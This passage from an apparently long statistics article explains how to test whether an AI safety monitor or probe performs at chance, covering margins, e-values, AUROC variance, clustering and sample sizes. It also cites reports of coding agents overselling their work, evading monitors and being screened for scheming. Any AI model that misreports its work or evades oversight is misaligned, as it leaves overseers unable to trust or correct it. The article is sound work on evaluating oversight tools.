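With an AUROC of 0.55, this factor is 1.10 when the trait is rare and rises to 1.11 as the trait becomes common, so the trait's odds grow by about a tenth per round. A trait that starts in 1% of outputs reaches 2.6% after 10 rounds and a majority after 48. With an AUROC of 0.51, it takes about 230 rounds to reach a majority.

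A developer who plans 10 rounds and can accept a doubling of the odds of a rare trait needs a factor per round of no more than 2^(1/10), or 1.072, which gives a margin of about 0.036. For 50 rounds, the margin is 0.007.

The calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the score distributions, because it depends only on how often one class outscores the other. It does assume a large pool, random pairing, and ties broken by a coin toss. It also assumes that outputs pass the trait on unchanged and that the reward model's preference stays the same as the outputs improve. The trait spreads faster under stricter selection. If the developer keeps the best of 16 outputs instead of the better of two, and the scores follow the normal model above, an AUROC of 0.55 raises the odds of a rare trait by about 35% per round.

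The table compares the three uses. The first two columns of results assume normally distributed scores with equal spread, and the last assumes a rare trait and selection between two outputs.

| AUROC per output | Positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate | AUROC after pooling 100 outputs | Growth in odds per round of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.1% | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.52 | 1.2% | 0.69 | 4% |
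| 0.55 | 1.6% | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 2.5% | 0.99 | 20% |

A classifier with an AUROC of 0.55 is close to useless for picking out single outputs to read, but it can identify a source fairly reliably from 100 outputs. So no single margin, including 0.05, suits every purpose.

### Margins borrowed from other fields

Psychologists base margins on the *smallest effect size of interest*, the smallest effect they would consider meaningful in theory or practice. Sometimes this effect can be derived from a theory. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a study of whether women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle as a signal to men. The redness did increase, but by less than the naked eye can detect, so it could not have worked as a signal. Researchers can also anchor the measurement to a separate judgment, such as whether patients say they feel better. One study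 used this method to estimate that the smallest important improvement on a common depression questionnaire is a drop of 17.5% from the starting score.

An evaluator who wants realistic tests could set an anchor in a similar way. They could vary how artificial the test transcripts look, measure the AUROC at each step, and see where the tested model's behaviour starts to change. The margin would have to be smaller than the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at that point.

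Riesthuis and colleagues propose setting the smallest effect size of interest for the AUROC by weighing costs against benefits. They reject general benchmarks, such as the convention that 0.7 to 0.8 is "acceptable", because these ignore what is at stake in a particular study. An AUROC of at least 0.80 might be necessary for an interviewing technique that improves eyewitness memory but takes long and expensive training, while 0.60 might be enough for a simple instruction that costs almost nothing.

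Those figures are thresholds for adoption, and they are usually too wide to serve as equivalence margins. For drugs, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) says in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) that a difference doctors can safely ignore should be smaller than the smallest difference patients would find important. Similarly, a developer might reasonably decline to deploy a monitor with an AUROC of 0.60, but 0.60 is still not equivalent to chance for someone who can pool outputs.

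Regulators also base the margin on a known effect. When giving patients a placebo would be unethical, a trial compares the new drug with an established one, and the new drug has to preserve a set fraction of the established drug's advantage over placebo. In the EMA's example, the interval for that advantage, estimated from past trials, is 10 to 16 points. A margin of 4 points then preserves at least 60% of the advantage, since (10 − 4)/10 = 60% at the cautious end of the interval.

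The same reasoning can apply to the repair of a known leak. In the first robot campaign, the lower end of the interval for the AUROC was 0.526, so the cautious estimate of the leak is 0.026 above chance. To show that randomising the launch order removed at least 60% of the leak, researchers would have to show that at most 40% remains, which gives a margin of about 0.010. The margin is tight because the first campaign measured the leak imprecisely. The reasoning also depends on what the EMA calls the constancy assumption, which here means that the classifier would still have found the leak in the new campaign if nobody had repaired it.

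Preserving a fraction of an established drug's effect is a sound way to show that a new drug beats placebo, but the EMA does not accept it by itself as a reason to call a loss of efficacy unimportant. If the established drug has a large effect, losing even a modest fraction of it can be serious. Similarly, if a leak had an AUROC of 0.95, a repair that removed 80% of the excess over chance would leave 0.59, and someone who pooled 100 outputs would reach 0.99.

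### Different margins above and below 0.5

The margin can be asymmetric around 0.5, because an AUROC above 0.5 may have different consequences from one equally far below it. In the selection example, an AUROC of 0.40 for an unwanted trait would make the trait rarer each round. The developer might therefore accept anything from 0.40 to 0.52. A 90% interval from 0.43 to 0.51 would then pass.

For a team that replaces random spot checks with a monitor, the margin below 0.5 matters more. Under the normal model, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.45 catches 0.6% of bad outputs at a 1% false-positive rate, so the team would do better reading outputs at random. If someone might reverse the scores, the two margins should be equal.

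The EMA usually requires symmetric margins in equivalence trials. An asymmetric margin for a classifier needs a reason that researchers can state before they see whether the estimate is above or below 0.5.

### Widening the margin to fit the sample

Halving the equivalence margin roughly quadruples the sample size a study needs, so it is tempting to settle the sample size first and then choose a margin it can support.

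The second robot campaign had only 48 episodes, so it could not pass TOST unless the margin was wider than 0.143. A researcher who wanted the study to be able to pass might therefore have chosen 0.15. But the leak in the first campaign had an estimated AUROC of 0.631, which is 0.131 above chance, so a margin of 0.15 would have counted that known leak as chance.

The EMA's draft says it is "not good practice to define an arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a relevant difference. Researchers should instead acknowledge that they cannot show equivalence to the expected standard. For a safety classifier, that means reporting the interval and calling the result inconclusive.

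Widening the margin after a failed test is worse. Suppose a study has a standard error of 0.015 and a margin of 0.05. A classifier with a true AUROC of 0.55 passes 5% of the time. If the researchers widen the margin to 0.07 whenever the first test fails, the classifier passes 38% of the time.

### Margins set after seeing the data

Researchers who already have the data but never set a margin can still report how close to chance the data show the classifier to be. The probe's 90% interval extends to 0.545, so the smallest symmetric margin it would pass is 0.045. This is a 95% confidence bound on the AUROC's distance from 0.5, meaning that over many studies, bounds computed this way are too small at most 5% of the time. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) argues that researchers should normally report this bound instead of a test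 result.

Reporting the bound is different from adopting 0.045 as the margin and claiming that the probe passed, because a margin chosen this way guarantees a pass, which is then not evidence of anything. Campbell and Gustafson point out that every study passes at a margin slightly wider than its own interval. Even a classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 would be "equivalent to chance" at a margin of about 0.45.

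Campbell and Gustafson argue that a test is valid if its margin is independent of the data. Setting the margin in advance is one way to guarantee this, but not the only one. The maker of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, tried to show that its drug was better than the alternative and failed. It had not set a margin for showing that the drug was no worse, but the FDA still accepted that claim. A standard margin for insulins already existed, 0.4 percentage points on a measure of blood sugar, and the trial's interval ended at 0.3, within that margin.

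Safety classifiers have no standard equivalence margin, so a margin first stated after the results are in is hard to defend, even if the researchers chose it honestly. Campbell and Gustafson suggest that someone independent should set the margin, since researchers have an incentive to publish a clear finding.

Regulators have let companies narrow a margin after seeing the results, but not widen it. Campbell and Gustafson quote European advice from 2001 about a trial that had to show a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. If the trial's confidence interval ran from 0.90 to 1.15, the company could claim that narrower range, but if it ran from 0.75 to 1.20, the company could not widen the margin to include it. Campbell and Gustafson observe that this might encourage companies to register the widest margin regulators will accept and shrink it later.

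The statistician Tie-Hua Ng also objected to claiming the narrowest margin that passes. An identical second study would confirm the claim only about half the time, because the margin is set at the limit of the first study's confidence interval. Ng therefore considered the approach exploratory and unsuitable for confirming a result. The EMA's draft adds that drawing conclusions from the observed interval can inflate the error rate in a trial that later tests secondary outcomes, unless the researchers planned for this.

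Koobs and Koning reply that these critics judge the bound as a test, but should judge it by how well it supports decisions. If the harm from a wrong decision grows with the AUROC's distance from 0.5, someone who calculates the harm at the bound can be 95% confident that the actual harm is no greater. A pass at a fixed margin gives all the relevant information only when the harm jumps at that margin and is flat on either side. Koobs and Koning doubt that this is common, since researchers would otherwise find margins easier to choose. In an article for *ERCIM News*, they add that neither experts nor conventions can supply a natural margin where none exists.

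The three derivations above support their argument, because catch rates, pooled AUROCs and the growth of a trait all change smoothly, with no jump at 0.05. Readers also have different requirements, and each can check their own against a reported bound. A bound of 0.045 would satisfy the developer who needed 0.076 for a monitor, but not the one who needed 0.036 for ten rounds of selection. Ng's objection shows that the bound is a poor guide to what a second study will find, but it doesn't make the bound invalid.

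Fixing the margin in advance is still useful because it commits the researchers to a standard they might fail to meet. They can report both.

### What e-values allow and what they cost

The confidence bound is valid only if researchers choose the confidence level beforehand. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can get a tighter margin by lowering the confidence. Suppose a classifier's true AUROC lies exactly on the edge of the margin, and researchers report the strictest level out of 1%, 5% and 10% at which it passes the equivalence test. It passes at all three levels in 1% of studies, only at the 5% and 10% levels in another 4%, and only at the 10% level in another 5%. If each false claim is weighted by one over its reported level, the average per study is 0.01/0.01 + 0.04/0.05 + 0.05/0.10, or 2.3. With a single level fixed in advance, the average would be at most 1.

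Koobs and Koning solve this with *e-values*. An e-value is a measure of evidence against a null hypothesis that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null is true. It is like the payout from a one-pound bet against the null at fair odds, which is unlikely to be large if the null is true. An e-value of 20 or more has at most a 1 in 20 chance of occurring under the null, so we can reject the null at the 5% level. In general, an e-value of E lets us reject the null at any level of 1/E or higher.

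This remains valid when someone picks the level α after seeing the data. A false rejection adds 1/α to the weighted total, but it requires an e-value of at least 1/α. The contribution therefore never exceeds the e-value, whose average is at most 1, so the total is also at most 1 on average, however the level is chosen.

To choose a margin after seeing the data, researchers compute an e-value for every possible margin. Wider margins are easier to establish and get larger e-values. Koobs and Koning call the result an equivalence curve. Readers may pick any point on it, either by choosing a margin and reading off the level or the other way round. If the margins above and below 0.5 can differ, each level has a set of possible pairs of margins, in which a tighter margin on one side requires a wider one on the other.

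For a normally distributed estimate with a known standard error, the e-value has a simple form. Aimed at a true AUROC of exactly 0.5, with x for the estimate minus 0.5, it is

E = exp(δ²/(2 SE²)) / cosh(xδ/SE²)

where cosh(y) is the average of exp(y) and exp(−y). The table applies this to the probe, with an estimate of 0.52 and a standard error of 0.015, and compares the results with ordinary confidence bounds.

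| Level | Tightest margin if the level was fixed in advance | Tightest margin if the level may be chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.039 | 0.054 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.058 |
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.066 |

Choosing afterwards therefore requires stronger evidence. At a margin of 0.05, the probe passed TOST with p = 0.023, but its e-value is only 6.1, which is too small to reject at any level stricter than 16%. For an estimate of exactly 0.5, the margin at the 5% level has to be 2.45 standard errors wide instead of 1.645. Reducing the margin to its original width would take about 2.2 times as much data.

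The guarantee also holds only on average over the levels that people choose. Suppose researchers quote the 1% level in half of their studies and are wrong in 1.5% of those, and quote the 10% level in the other half and are wrong in 5%. The ratios of actual to quoted error are 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1, so the guarantee holds even though the 1% claims are wrong more often than stated. For an AUROC, the guarantee is also approximate, because the estimate is only roughly normal and its standard error is itself an estimate.

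E-values are easier to combine than p-values. Koobs and Koning show that researchers can multiply them across independent studies and average them across analyses of the same data. If a second, independent study of the probe gave the same result, the combined e-value at a margin of 0.05 would be 37, enough to reject at the 5% level. E-values suit a team that keeps collecting transcripts and cannot say in advance how many it will have. A team that can derive its margin from a known use of the classifier gets more power from the same data by fixing the margin and running TOST.

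## Computing a trustworthy confidence interval

The intervals so far assume the standard error is known, but researchers have to estimate it. If their estimate is too small, the interval will be too narrow and more likely to fit inside the equivalence margin. The test is then more likely to conclude wrongly that the classifier performs at chance.

### Placement values and the variance formulas

A positive's *placement value* is the share of negatives that it outscores, and a negative's is the share of positives that outscore it, with ties counted as half. The average of either set is the AUROC. In the earlier example with six outputs, the positives have placement values of 1, 0.83 and 0.33, the negatives have 0.50, 0.67 and 1, and both sets average 0.72.

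The more the placement values vary, the more the AUROC depends on which outputs happened to enter the sample. Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, give the exact variance, which is the square of the standard error. For m positives and n negatives, all independent, it is

variance = [(n − 1)V₊ + (m − 1)V₋ + A(1 − A) − T/4] / (mn)

Here V₊ and V₋ are the population variances of the positives' and negatives' placement values, A is the true AUROC, and T is the probability that a random positive and a random negative tie. In large samples, the variance of the estimated AUROC is close to V₊/m + V₋/n. The common formulas differ mainly in what they use for V₊ and V₋.

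**Identical distributions.** If both classes have the same continuous distribution of scores, a positive is equally likely to land anywhere among the negatives. Its placement value is then uniform between 0 and 1, which has a variance of 1/12. Putting 1/12 for V₊ and V₋, ½ for A and 0 for T gives

variance = (m + n + 1) / (12mn)

This formula needs only the two sample sizes, so it is convenient for planning a study.

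**Hanley-McNeil.** The 1982 paper on the meaning of the AUROC also has a variance formula, now named after its authors. It assumes that the scores follow exponential distributions, which makes the variance depend only on the AUROC and the sample sizes:

variance = A(1 − A)/(mn) × [1 + (m − 1)(1 − A)/(2 − A) + (n − 1)A/(1 + A)]

Hanley and McNeil meant the formula to be cautious, but Brunner and Konietschke point out that other distributions can have a larger variance than it gives. It is also no more cautious than (m + n + 1)/(12mn) at chance, because when A is 0.5, both fractions in the brackets equal 1/3 and the formula reduces exactly to that expression.

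**DeLong.** DeLong's method assumes no particular distribution and estimates both variances from the data:

variance = S₊²/m + S₋²/n

where S₊² and S₋² are the sample variances of the placement values. For the six outputs these are 0.120 and 0.065, so the standard error is 0.25 and the 90% interval runs from 0.31 to beyond 1. DeLong's estimate is slightly biased in small samples, and Brunner and Konietschke provide an unbiased version, which gives 0.22 for the same six outputs. With identical continuous distributions, DeLong overstates the variance by only one part in m + n + 1.

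In *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025) simulated a classifier with an AUROC of about 0.76. DeLong's 95% interval contained the true value 90% of the time with 20 outputs and 94% of the time with 200. They also proved that DeLong's interval is the same as one credited to Sen, although earlier work had compared the two as competing methods.

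**The distribution-free ceiling.** For independent outputs, whatever the distributions, the variance cannot exceed

A(1 − A) / min(m, n)

When the AUROC is 0.5 and negatives are plentiful, the ceiling on the variance is 1/(4m), where m is the number of positives. The identical-distribution formula gives about 1/(12m), so the true variance can be up to three times as large and the interval up to 1.73 times as wide. The ceiling helps when checking a paper that reports an AUROC and sample sizes but no interval.

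### Why an AUROC of 0.5 does not justify the simplest formula

A classifier can perform at chance even when its scores are distributed differently in the two classes, so the identical-distribution formula may not apply. In *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, Grendár (2025) drew 1,000 values from each of two normal distributions with the same mean, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 3. Over 10,000 repetitions, the AUROC averaged 0.50001. Its standard deviation was 0.0155, close to the ceiling of 0.0158, whereas the identical-distribution formula gives 0.0129.

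This happens because nearly every value from the wide distribution lies above or below almost all of the narrow one, so its placement value is close to 0 or 1. The variance of these placement values is about 1/4 instead of 1/12. A nominal 90% interval based on 0.0129 would contain the true AUROC only about 83% of the time.

The size of the error depends on which class is scarce. The table shows the standard error when both classes have normally distributed scores with the same mean, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

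| Spread of the positives' scores | 1,000 positives, 1,000 negatives | 100 positives, 10,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the negatives' | 0.0129 | 0.0290 |
| 1.5 times the negatives' | 0.0131 | 0.0350 |
| 30 times the negatives' | 0.0156 | 0.0492 |
| Ceiling for any distributions | 0.0158 | 0.0500 |

A moderate difference in spread barely affects the interval when the sample sizes are equal, but widens it by a fifth when there are few positives. The second case is realistic for a safety classifier, since sabotage is usually rare and a monitor may give some sabotaged outputs very high scores and others very low ones. The formula can also overestimate the standard error. If the 10,000 negatives had 30 times the spread of the positives, the true standard error would be about 0.005, far below the formula's 0.0290.

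### One dataset, four intervals

Suppose a probe scores 400 sabotaged outputs and 4,000 honest ones, with no ties. Of the sabotaged outputs, 80 score above every honest output, 64 score below every honest output, and the other 256 are spread evenly among the honest outputs. The placement values are 1 for the first group, 0 for the second, and ½ on average for the third, so the AUROC is (80 + 128)/400, or 0.52.

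DeLong's method uses the variance of each class's placement values. The variance is 0.143 for the positives and 0.034 for the negatives, whose values run evenly from 0.20 to 0.84. The standard error is √(0.143/400 + 0.034/4,000), or 0.0192.

| Method | Standard error | 90% interval | Inside 0.45 to 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical distributions | 0.0151 | 0.495 to 0.545 | Yes |
| Hanley-McNeil | 0.0153 | 0.495 to 0.545 | Yes |
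| DeLong | 0.0192 | 0.488 to 0.552 | No |
| Ceiling | 0.0250 | 0.479 to 0.561 | No |

The first two methods would let the researchers declare equivalence, but only because they don't account for how the scores are distributed. DeLong's interval is the one to report. Most of its extra width comes from the 144 sabotaged outputs at the extremes.

### The bootstrap, and outputs that share a prompt

The *bootstrap* estimates sampling noise by simulation. Researchers draw 400 positives at random from the original 400, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They do the same for the negatives, recompute the AUROC, and repeat this a few thousand times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results form a 90% interval. This interval should nearly match DeLong's for independent outputs in a sample of this size.

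Outputs are often not independent. An evaluator may sample ten answers to each prompt or cut one long conversation into many pieces, and scores within such a group (a *cluster*) tend to be similar.

If every cluster has k outputs of the same class, and the placement values of two outputs in a cluster have a correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (k − 1)ρ

Suppose a probe has the same sample sizes and AUROC of 0.52, but similar score distributions in the two classes, so that the simple standard error of 0.0151 is right for independent outputs. Suppose also that the 400 sabotaged outputs come from 40 prompts and the 4,000 honest ones from 400 other prompts, with ten outputs per prompt, and that scores for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2. The variance then grows by a factor of 2.8, so the 400 sabotaged outputs provide about as much information as 143 independent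 ones. The standard error rises to 0.0253, and the 90% interval widens from 0.495–0.545 to 0.478–0.562, which no longer fits inside the margin.

The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole clusters and keeps every output in them. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) uses it for breast scans, drawing patients instead of images because images of one patient share the same anatomy. DeLong's standard method does not suit such data because it assumes independent observations. Qi and colleagues also used a cluster bootstrap with their coding judges, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought clustered standard errors to language-model evaluation more generally.

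When each prompt produces both positives and negatives, the bootstrap has to resample them together. If a prompt raises the scores of all its outputs, the higher positive scores raise the AUROC and the higher negative scores lower it, so the two effects partly cancel. With 40 prompts that each produce ten positives and ten negatives, and a correlation of 0.2 between any two outputs from the same prompt, the interval would be about a tenth narrower than for independent outputs. Resampling the two classes separately would ignore this cancellation and give an interval that is much too wide.

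Clusters can also exist at several levels, for example when one template generates many prompts. Researchers should resample at the highest level they want to generalise beyond. If that leaves only a few clusters, the bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. With ten equal clusters, it understates the variance by about a tenth.

### Classifiers trained on the same data

The formulas above assume that the classifier is fixed before it is run on the test outputs. That holds for a language model with a fixed prompt, but a probe must be trained on labelled outputs, which are often so scarce that researchers want to use them for testing too.

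Testing on the training data makes a useless classifier look useful. Lieli and Hsu (2018), in *Using the area under an estimated ROC curve*, fitted logistic regressions to random features that had no relation to the labels. They tested whether the AUROC on the same data exceeded 0.5, at a nominal 5% level. The test rejected about 10% of the time with one feature, 30% to 45% with three, and over 90% with ten. Using 5,000 observations instead of 100 hardly reduced these rates. The test rejects too often even with one feature because fitting the regression determines whether high or low values count as positive, generally in whichever direction happens to fit the sample.

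A probe truly at chance will often fail an equivalence test run on its training data. A linear probe with more features than training outputs can usually separate any labelling perfectly, so its AUROC on that data would be 1. Lieli and Hsu's simplest remedy is to test on a separate sample, which makes the standard methods valid again but leaves less data for both training and testing.

*Cross-validation* is meant to avoid that drawback. In K-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into K parts, train on all but one, score the remaining part, and rotate until every output has a score from a classifier that did not train on it. The scores are not independent, because the K classifiers share most of their training data. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) explain in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that each output affects the result both when it is scored and when it helps train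 the classifiers that score the others. DeLong's formula accounts for only the first effect. Repeating the procedure with new random splits averages out the noise from splitting, but not the noise from having a limited sample.

According to earlier work that O'Connell and Speiser cite, no method can estimate the variance of K-fold cross-validation without bias for every distribution. But valid large-sample intervals exist for classifiers that change little when one training example changes. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) provides some for average error rates. According to the paper, the most popular cross-validated t-tests have no guarantee of correctness.

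Cross-validation can also bias the AUROC itself. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied the version that holds out one example at a time and pools all the scores. Holding out a positive leaves slightly fewer positives in the training set, so a model that has learned little and mostly predicts the average label gives that positive a slightly lower score. Holding out a negative has the opposite effect. On purely random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23.

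This bias is dangerous for equivalence testing because it can lower the AUROC of a classifier with a real but weak signal into the equivalence margin. Across 49 real datasets, Austin and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.74 with the standard method and 0.81 with a corrected one. For each held-out example, their correction removes a random training example of the opposite class, so that every training set has the same class balance. Keeping the class balance identical in every fold also works, but the match must be exact. When five examples were held out at a time and could not match the overall class balance, AUROCs on random data stayed below 0.45.

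### When retraining changes the AUROC

A separate test set gives a valid interval for one trained probe. To claim that probes of this kind perform at chance, one also has to consider that another probe trained the same way might do better.

Kampf and colleagues' simulations show how much the two claims can differ. They trained logistic regressions with 100 features on 800 examples and tested them on 200 more. DeLong's 95% interval contained the trained model's AUROC 95% of the time, but it contained the AUROC of a logistic regression with the true coefficients only 68% of the time. With ten times as much data, the latter figure rose to 90%. A probe trained on too few examples may therefore pass an equivalence test even though the same method would find a signal with more data.

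Random choices in training matter as well, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe this with a two-level model. Each training run has its own true AUROC, which varies around the method's average with variance σ². Measuring it on a finite set of test items adds a variance of v. If each of R runs has a fresh test sample, then

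variance of the average AUROC = (σ² + v) / R

A larger test set reduces v but leaves σ² unchanged, so only more runs can reduce that part.

They applied the model to a study of two methods for training an image model, with two runs per method. The AUROC measured how well each image model distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. The methods averaged 0.702 and 0.708, a difference within the 0.01 margin, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, and the equivalence test failed (p = 0.33).

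The study had almost no chance of establishing equivalence. The AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.008 between runs, and in a simulation with that variation, two runs per method established equivalence only about 3% of the time even when the methods were identical. By Knopov and Shvai's power formula, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence would require twelve runs per method, or about 42 if the true difference equalled the observed one. Twelve is only a rough guide because two runs per method give an imprecise estimate of the variance between runs, σ². The required number could plausibly be anywhere from four into the thousands.

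They recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, followed by a fresh experiment. This procedure was tested on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers. Choosing the experiment's size from the variance estimated in the pilot gave a 60% to 66% chance of passing instead of the intended 80%, because the estimate was too low in most pilots. Using an upper confidence bound on the variance raised the chance to 78–80%.

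Comparing one classifier with 0.5 changes the calculation. Knopov and Shvai's runs all used the same test images, so if those images happened to be easy, the AUROCs of both methods would rise together and the rise would largely cancel in the difference. With a fixed 0.5 there is no such cancellation, so sampling error from the test set stays in the result however many times researchers retrain the classifier. However, only one method now contributes variation between runs, which halves that part of the variance.

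Suppose retraining changes a probe's AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.008, the test set adds noise of 0.015, and all runs share 80% of that noise variance because they score the same outputs. One run has a standard error of 0.017. Averaging twelve runs lowers it only to 0.0137, and more runs cannot lower it below 0.0134. The twelve AUROCs would still look very consistent, and a researcher who treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.003, less than a quarter of the true value. The 0.003 figure describes uncertainty in the method's average on this particular test set, so a claim about new outputs needs 0.0137 instead.

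Researchers can include both sources of noise by resampling the runs and the test outputs together. Knopov and Shvai simulated two identical methods with large variation between runs. A 95% bootstrap interval that resampled only the test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Resampling both runs and items raised this to 84% with two runs per method and to 94–95% with five to eight.

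## Sample size and power when the behaviour is rare

An equivalence test with a tight margin needs many acceptable outputs and many bad ones. Acceptable outputs are usually plentiful, but bad ones may occur once in a thousand outputs or less. The number of bad outputs therefore often determines whether a study can support a claim of chance performance, and researchers can calculate this before they collect data.

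### The power formula

TOST passes when the estimated AUROC lies between 0.5 − δ + 1.645 × SE and 0.5 + δ − 1.645 × SE. Let θ be the true AUROC minus 0.5. If the estimate is normally distributed around the true AUROC, the probability that it lands in this window is

power = Φ((δ − θ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((δ + θ)/SE − 1.645) − 1

or zero when the expression is negative. Knopov and Shvai derive the same formula for comparing two training methods. For a classifier truly at chance, θ is 0 and the formula becomes

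power = 2Φ(δ/SE − 1.645) − 1

The estimate can fall above or below the window, so 80% power allows a 10% chance of each. Φ(δ/SE − 1.645) must therefore be 0.90, which makes δ/SE about 2.93. With a margin δ of 0.05, the standard error can be at most 0.0171.

The variance formula for identical distributions converts this into a required number of outputs. With n outputs in each class, the variance is about 1/(6n), so n must be about 1.427/δ². With m positives and unlimited negatives, the variance is about 1/(12m), so m must be about 0.714/δ². The distribution-free upper bound on the variance is 1/(4m) near chance, so the worst case requires 2.14/δ² positives.

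| True AUROC | Margin | Balanced design: outputs per class | Unlimited negatives: positives | Worst-case variance: positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 571 | 286 | 857 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 3,570 | 1,784 | 5,350 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 14,300 | 7,140 | 21,400 |
| 0.51 | 0.05 | 673 | 337 | 1,010 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 10,300 | 5,150 | 15,450 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | no number is enough | no number is enough | no number is enough |

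These sample sizes are all for tests at the 5% significance level with 80% power. Raising the power to 90% takes 26% more outputs when the true AUROC is 0.5.

If the true AUROC is 0.51 rather than 0.5, the required sample size grows only slightly with a margin of 0.05 but nearly triples with a margin of 0.02, because the difference from chance is then half the margin. With a margin of 0.01, the true AUROC is exactly at the limit, so the classifier passes the equivalence test at most 5% of the time, however much data the researchers collect. Planning for a true AUROC of exactly 0.5 gives the smallest required sample size, but few real classifiers will be that close to chance.

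These numbers are large because the margins are small, not because equivalence tests need unusually large samples. With unlimited negatives, an ordinary two-sided test needs about 65 positives for an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC of 0.60. An equivalence test needs about 71 for the same chance of showing that a classifier at chance has an AUROC within 0.10 of 0.5.

The tightest margins are unattainable when the behaviour is rare. Keeping the AUROC below 0.60 after pooling 10,000 outputs requires a margin of 0.001, and testing against that margin requires over 700,000 positives. Testing whole sources instead of single outputs doesn't help, because although it requires only 71 bad sources, each has to supply 10,000 outputs.

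### When no result could pass

If 1.645 standard errors is at least as large as the equivalence margin, no estimate can pass the test, not even one of exactly 0.5. With 30 positives and unlimited negatives, the standard error is 0.053, so the 90% interval extends 0.087 on each side of the estimate. A test with 30 positives therefore cannot show that a classifier is within 0.05 of chance.

The next table gives the limits for other numbers of positives, again with unlimited negatives and identical score distributions.

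| Positives | Margin below which no estimate passes | Margin with 80% power at a true AUROC of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.087 | 0.154 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.084 |
| 300 | 0.027 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

With a margin of 0.05, no estimate can pass the equivalence test if there are fewer than 91 positives, and at 91 the estimate would have to be almost exactly 0.5.

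The limit depends on the estimated standard error, which varies from sample to sample. Under DeLong's method, 30 positives would pass if the standard deviation of their placement values were below 0.17, but the expected value is 0.29, so this almost never happens by luck. Lucky passes are more common in very small studies, such as Knopov and Shvai's with two training runs per method, because two runs of the same method sometimes agree closely by accident. Such a pass is weak evidence of equivalence, since each method's runs can agree just as closely when the methods differ by the full margin.

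The spread of placement values can also truly be much narrower. If sabotaged outputs all score near the middle of the honest ones, the true standard error is smaller than the table implies, and fewer positives are enough. Researchers would need earlier data to justify planning for fewer positives on this basis.

### The scarcer class sets the limit

If one output in 1,000 is sabotaged, finding 286 sabotaged outputs requires labelling about 286,000. That takes nearly 4,800 hours at one minute per label, and it produces far more negatives than the test can use. The table shows the power with 286 positives, a margin of 0.05 and a classifier truly at chance.

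| Negatives | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 286 | 0.0242 | 33% |
| 572 | 0.0209 | 54% |
| 1,430 | 0.0187 | 70% |
| 2,860 | 0.0179 | 75% |
| 28,600 | 0.0172 | 80% |
| 285,714 | 0.0171 | 80% |

Ten negatives per positive give most of the benefit of adding negatives, and going beyond a hundred adds almost nothing. If the classifier is expensive to run, as a human rater is, researchers can give it all the positives and a random sample of the negatives.

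Near chance, positives and negatives contribute equally to the variance in a balanced design, so adding unlimited negatives can at most halve the number of positives needed. Extra negatives help even less when a classifier performs well. *How many cases to power an AUC analysis?* (Shrestha and Dahal, 2026), a guide for makers of medical devices, estimates the sample needed to show that an AUROC exceeds 0.90 when the true value is 0.93. A balanced study needs 312 positives and 312 negatives, while a study with 2,502 negatives, about eight times as many, still needs 278 positives.

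Natural rates of bad behaviour vary a lot. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce, 2026) used a language-model judge to study 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public dataset that supplied many of the sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling, where the agent misrepresented how complete or well tested its work was. At that rate, collecting 286 positives would require about 15,900 sessions, while 8,600 sessions would yield about 155 positives and give 38% power at a margin of 0.05.

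More serious behaviour can be far rarer. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers coherent scheming. The alert rate was at most about one in 10,000 trajectories, though this is not a true base rate because a monitor can miss cases. At that rate, finding 286 positives would require almost three million labelled trajectories, and there would be no natural positives to test at the highest level.

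Rare positives also tend to cluster. In Transluce's data, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, the other behaviour it measured. Suppose a study had 160 positives, 80 of them from one user, and the placement values of those 80 had a pairwise correlation of just 0.05. All 160 together would provide about as much information as 54 independent positives, which is too few for any estimate to pass at a margin of 0.05.

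### An example with 27 positives

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's own confidence reveals deception. With each answer, the model reported how likely the answer was to be correct (its belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer (its commitment). A second model, GPT-5-Nano, read each answer and its reasoning and flagged the deceptive ones. The classifier being tested used low belief or low commitment as its score for deception.

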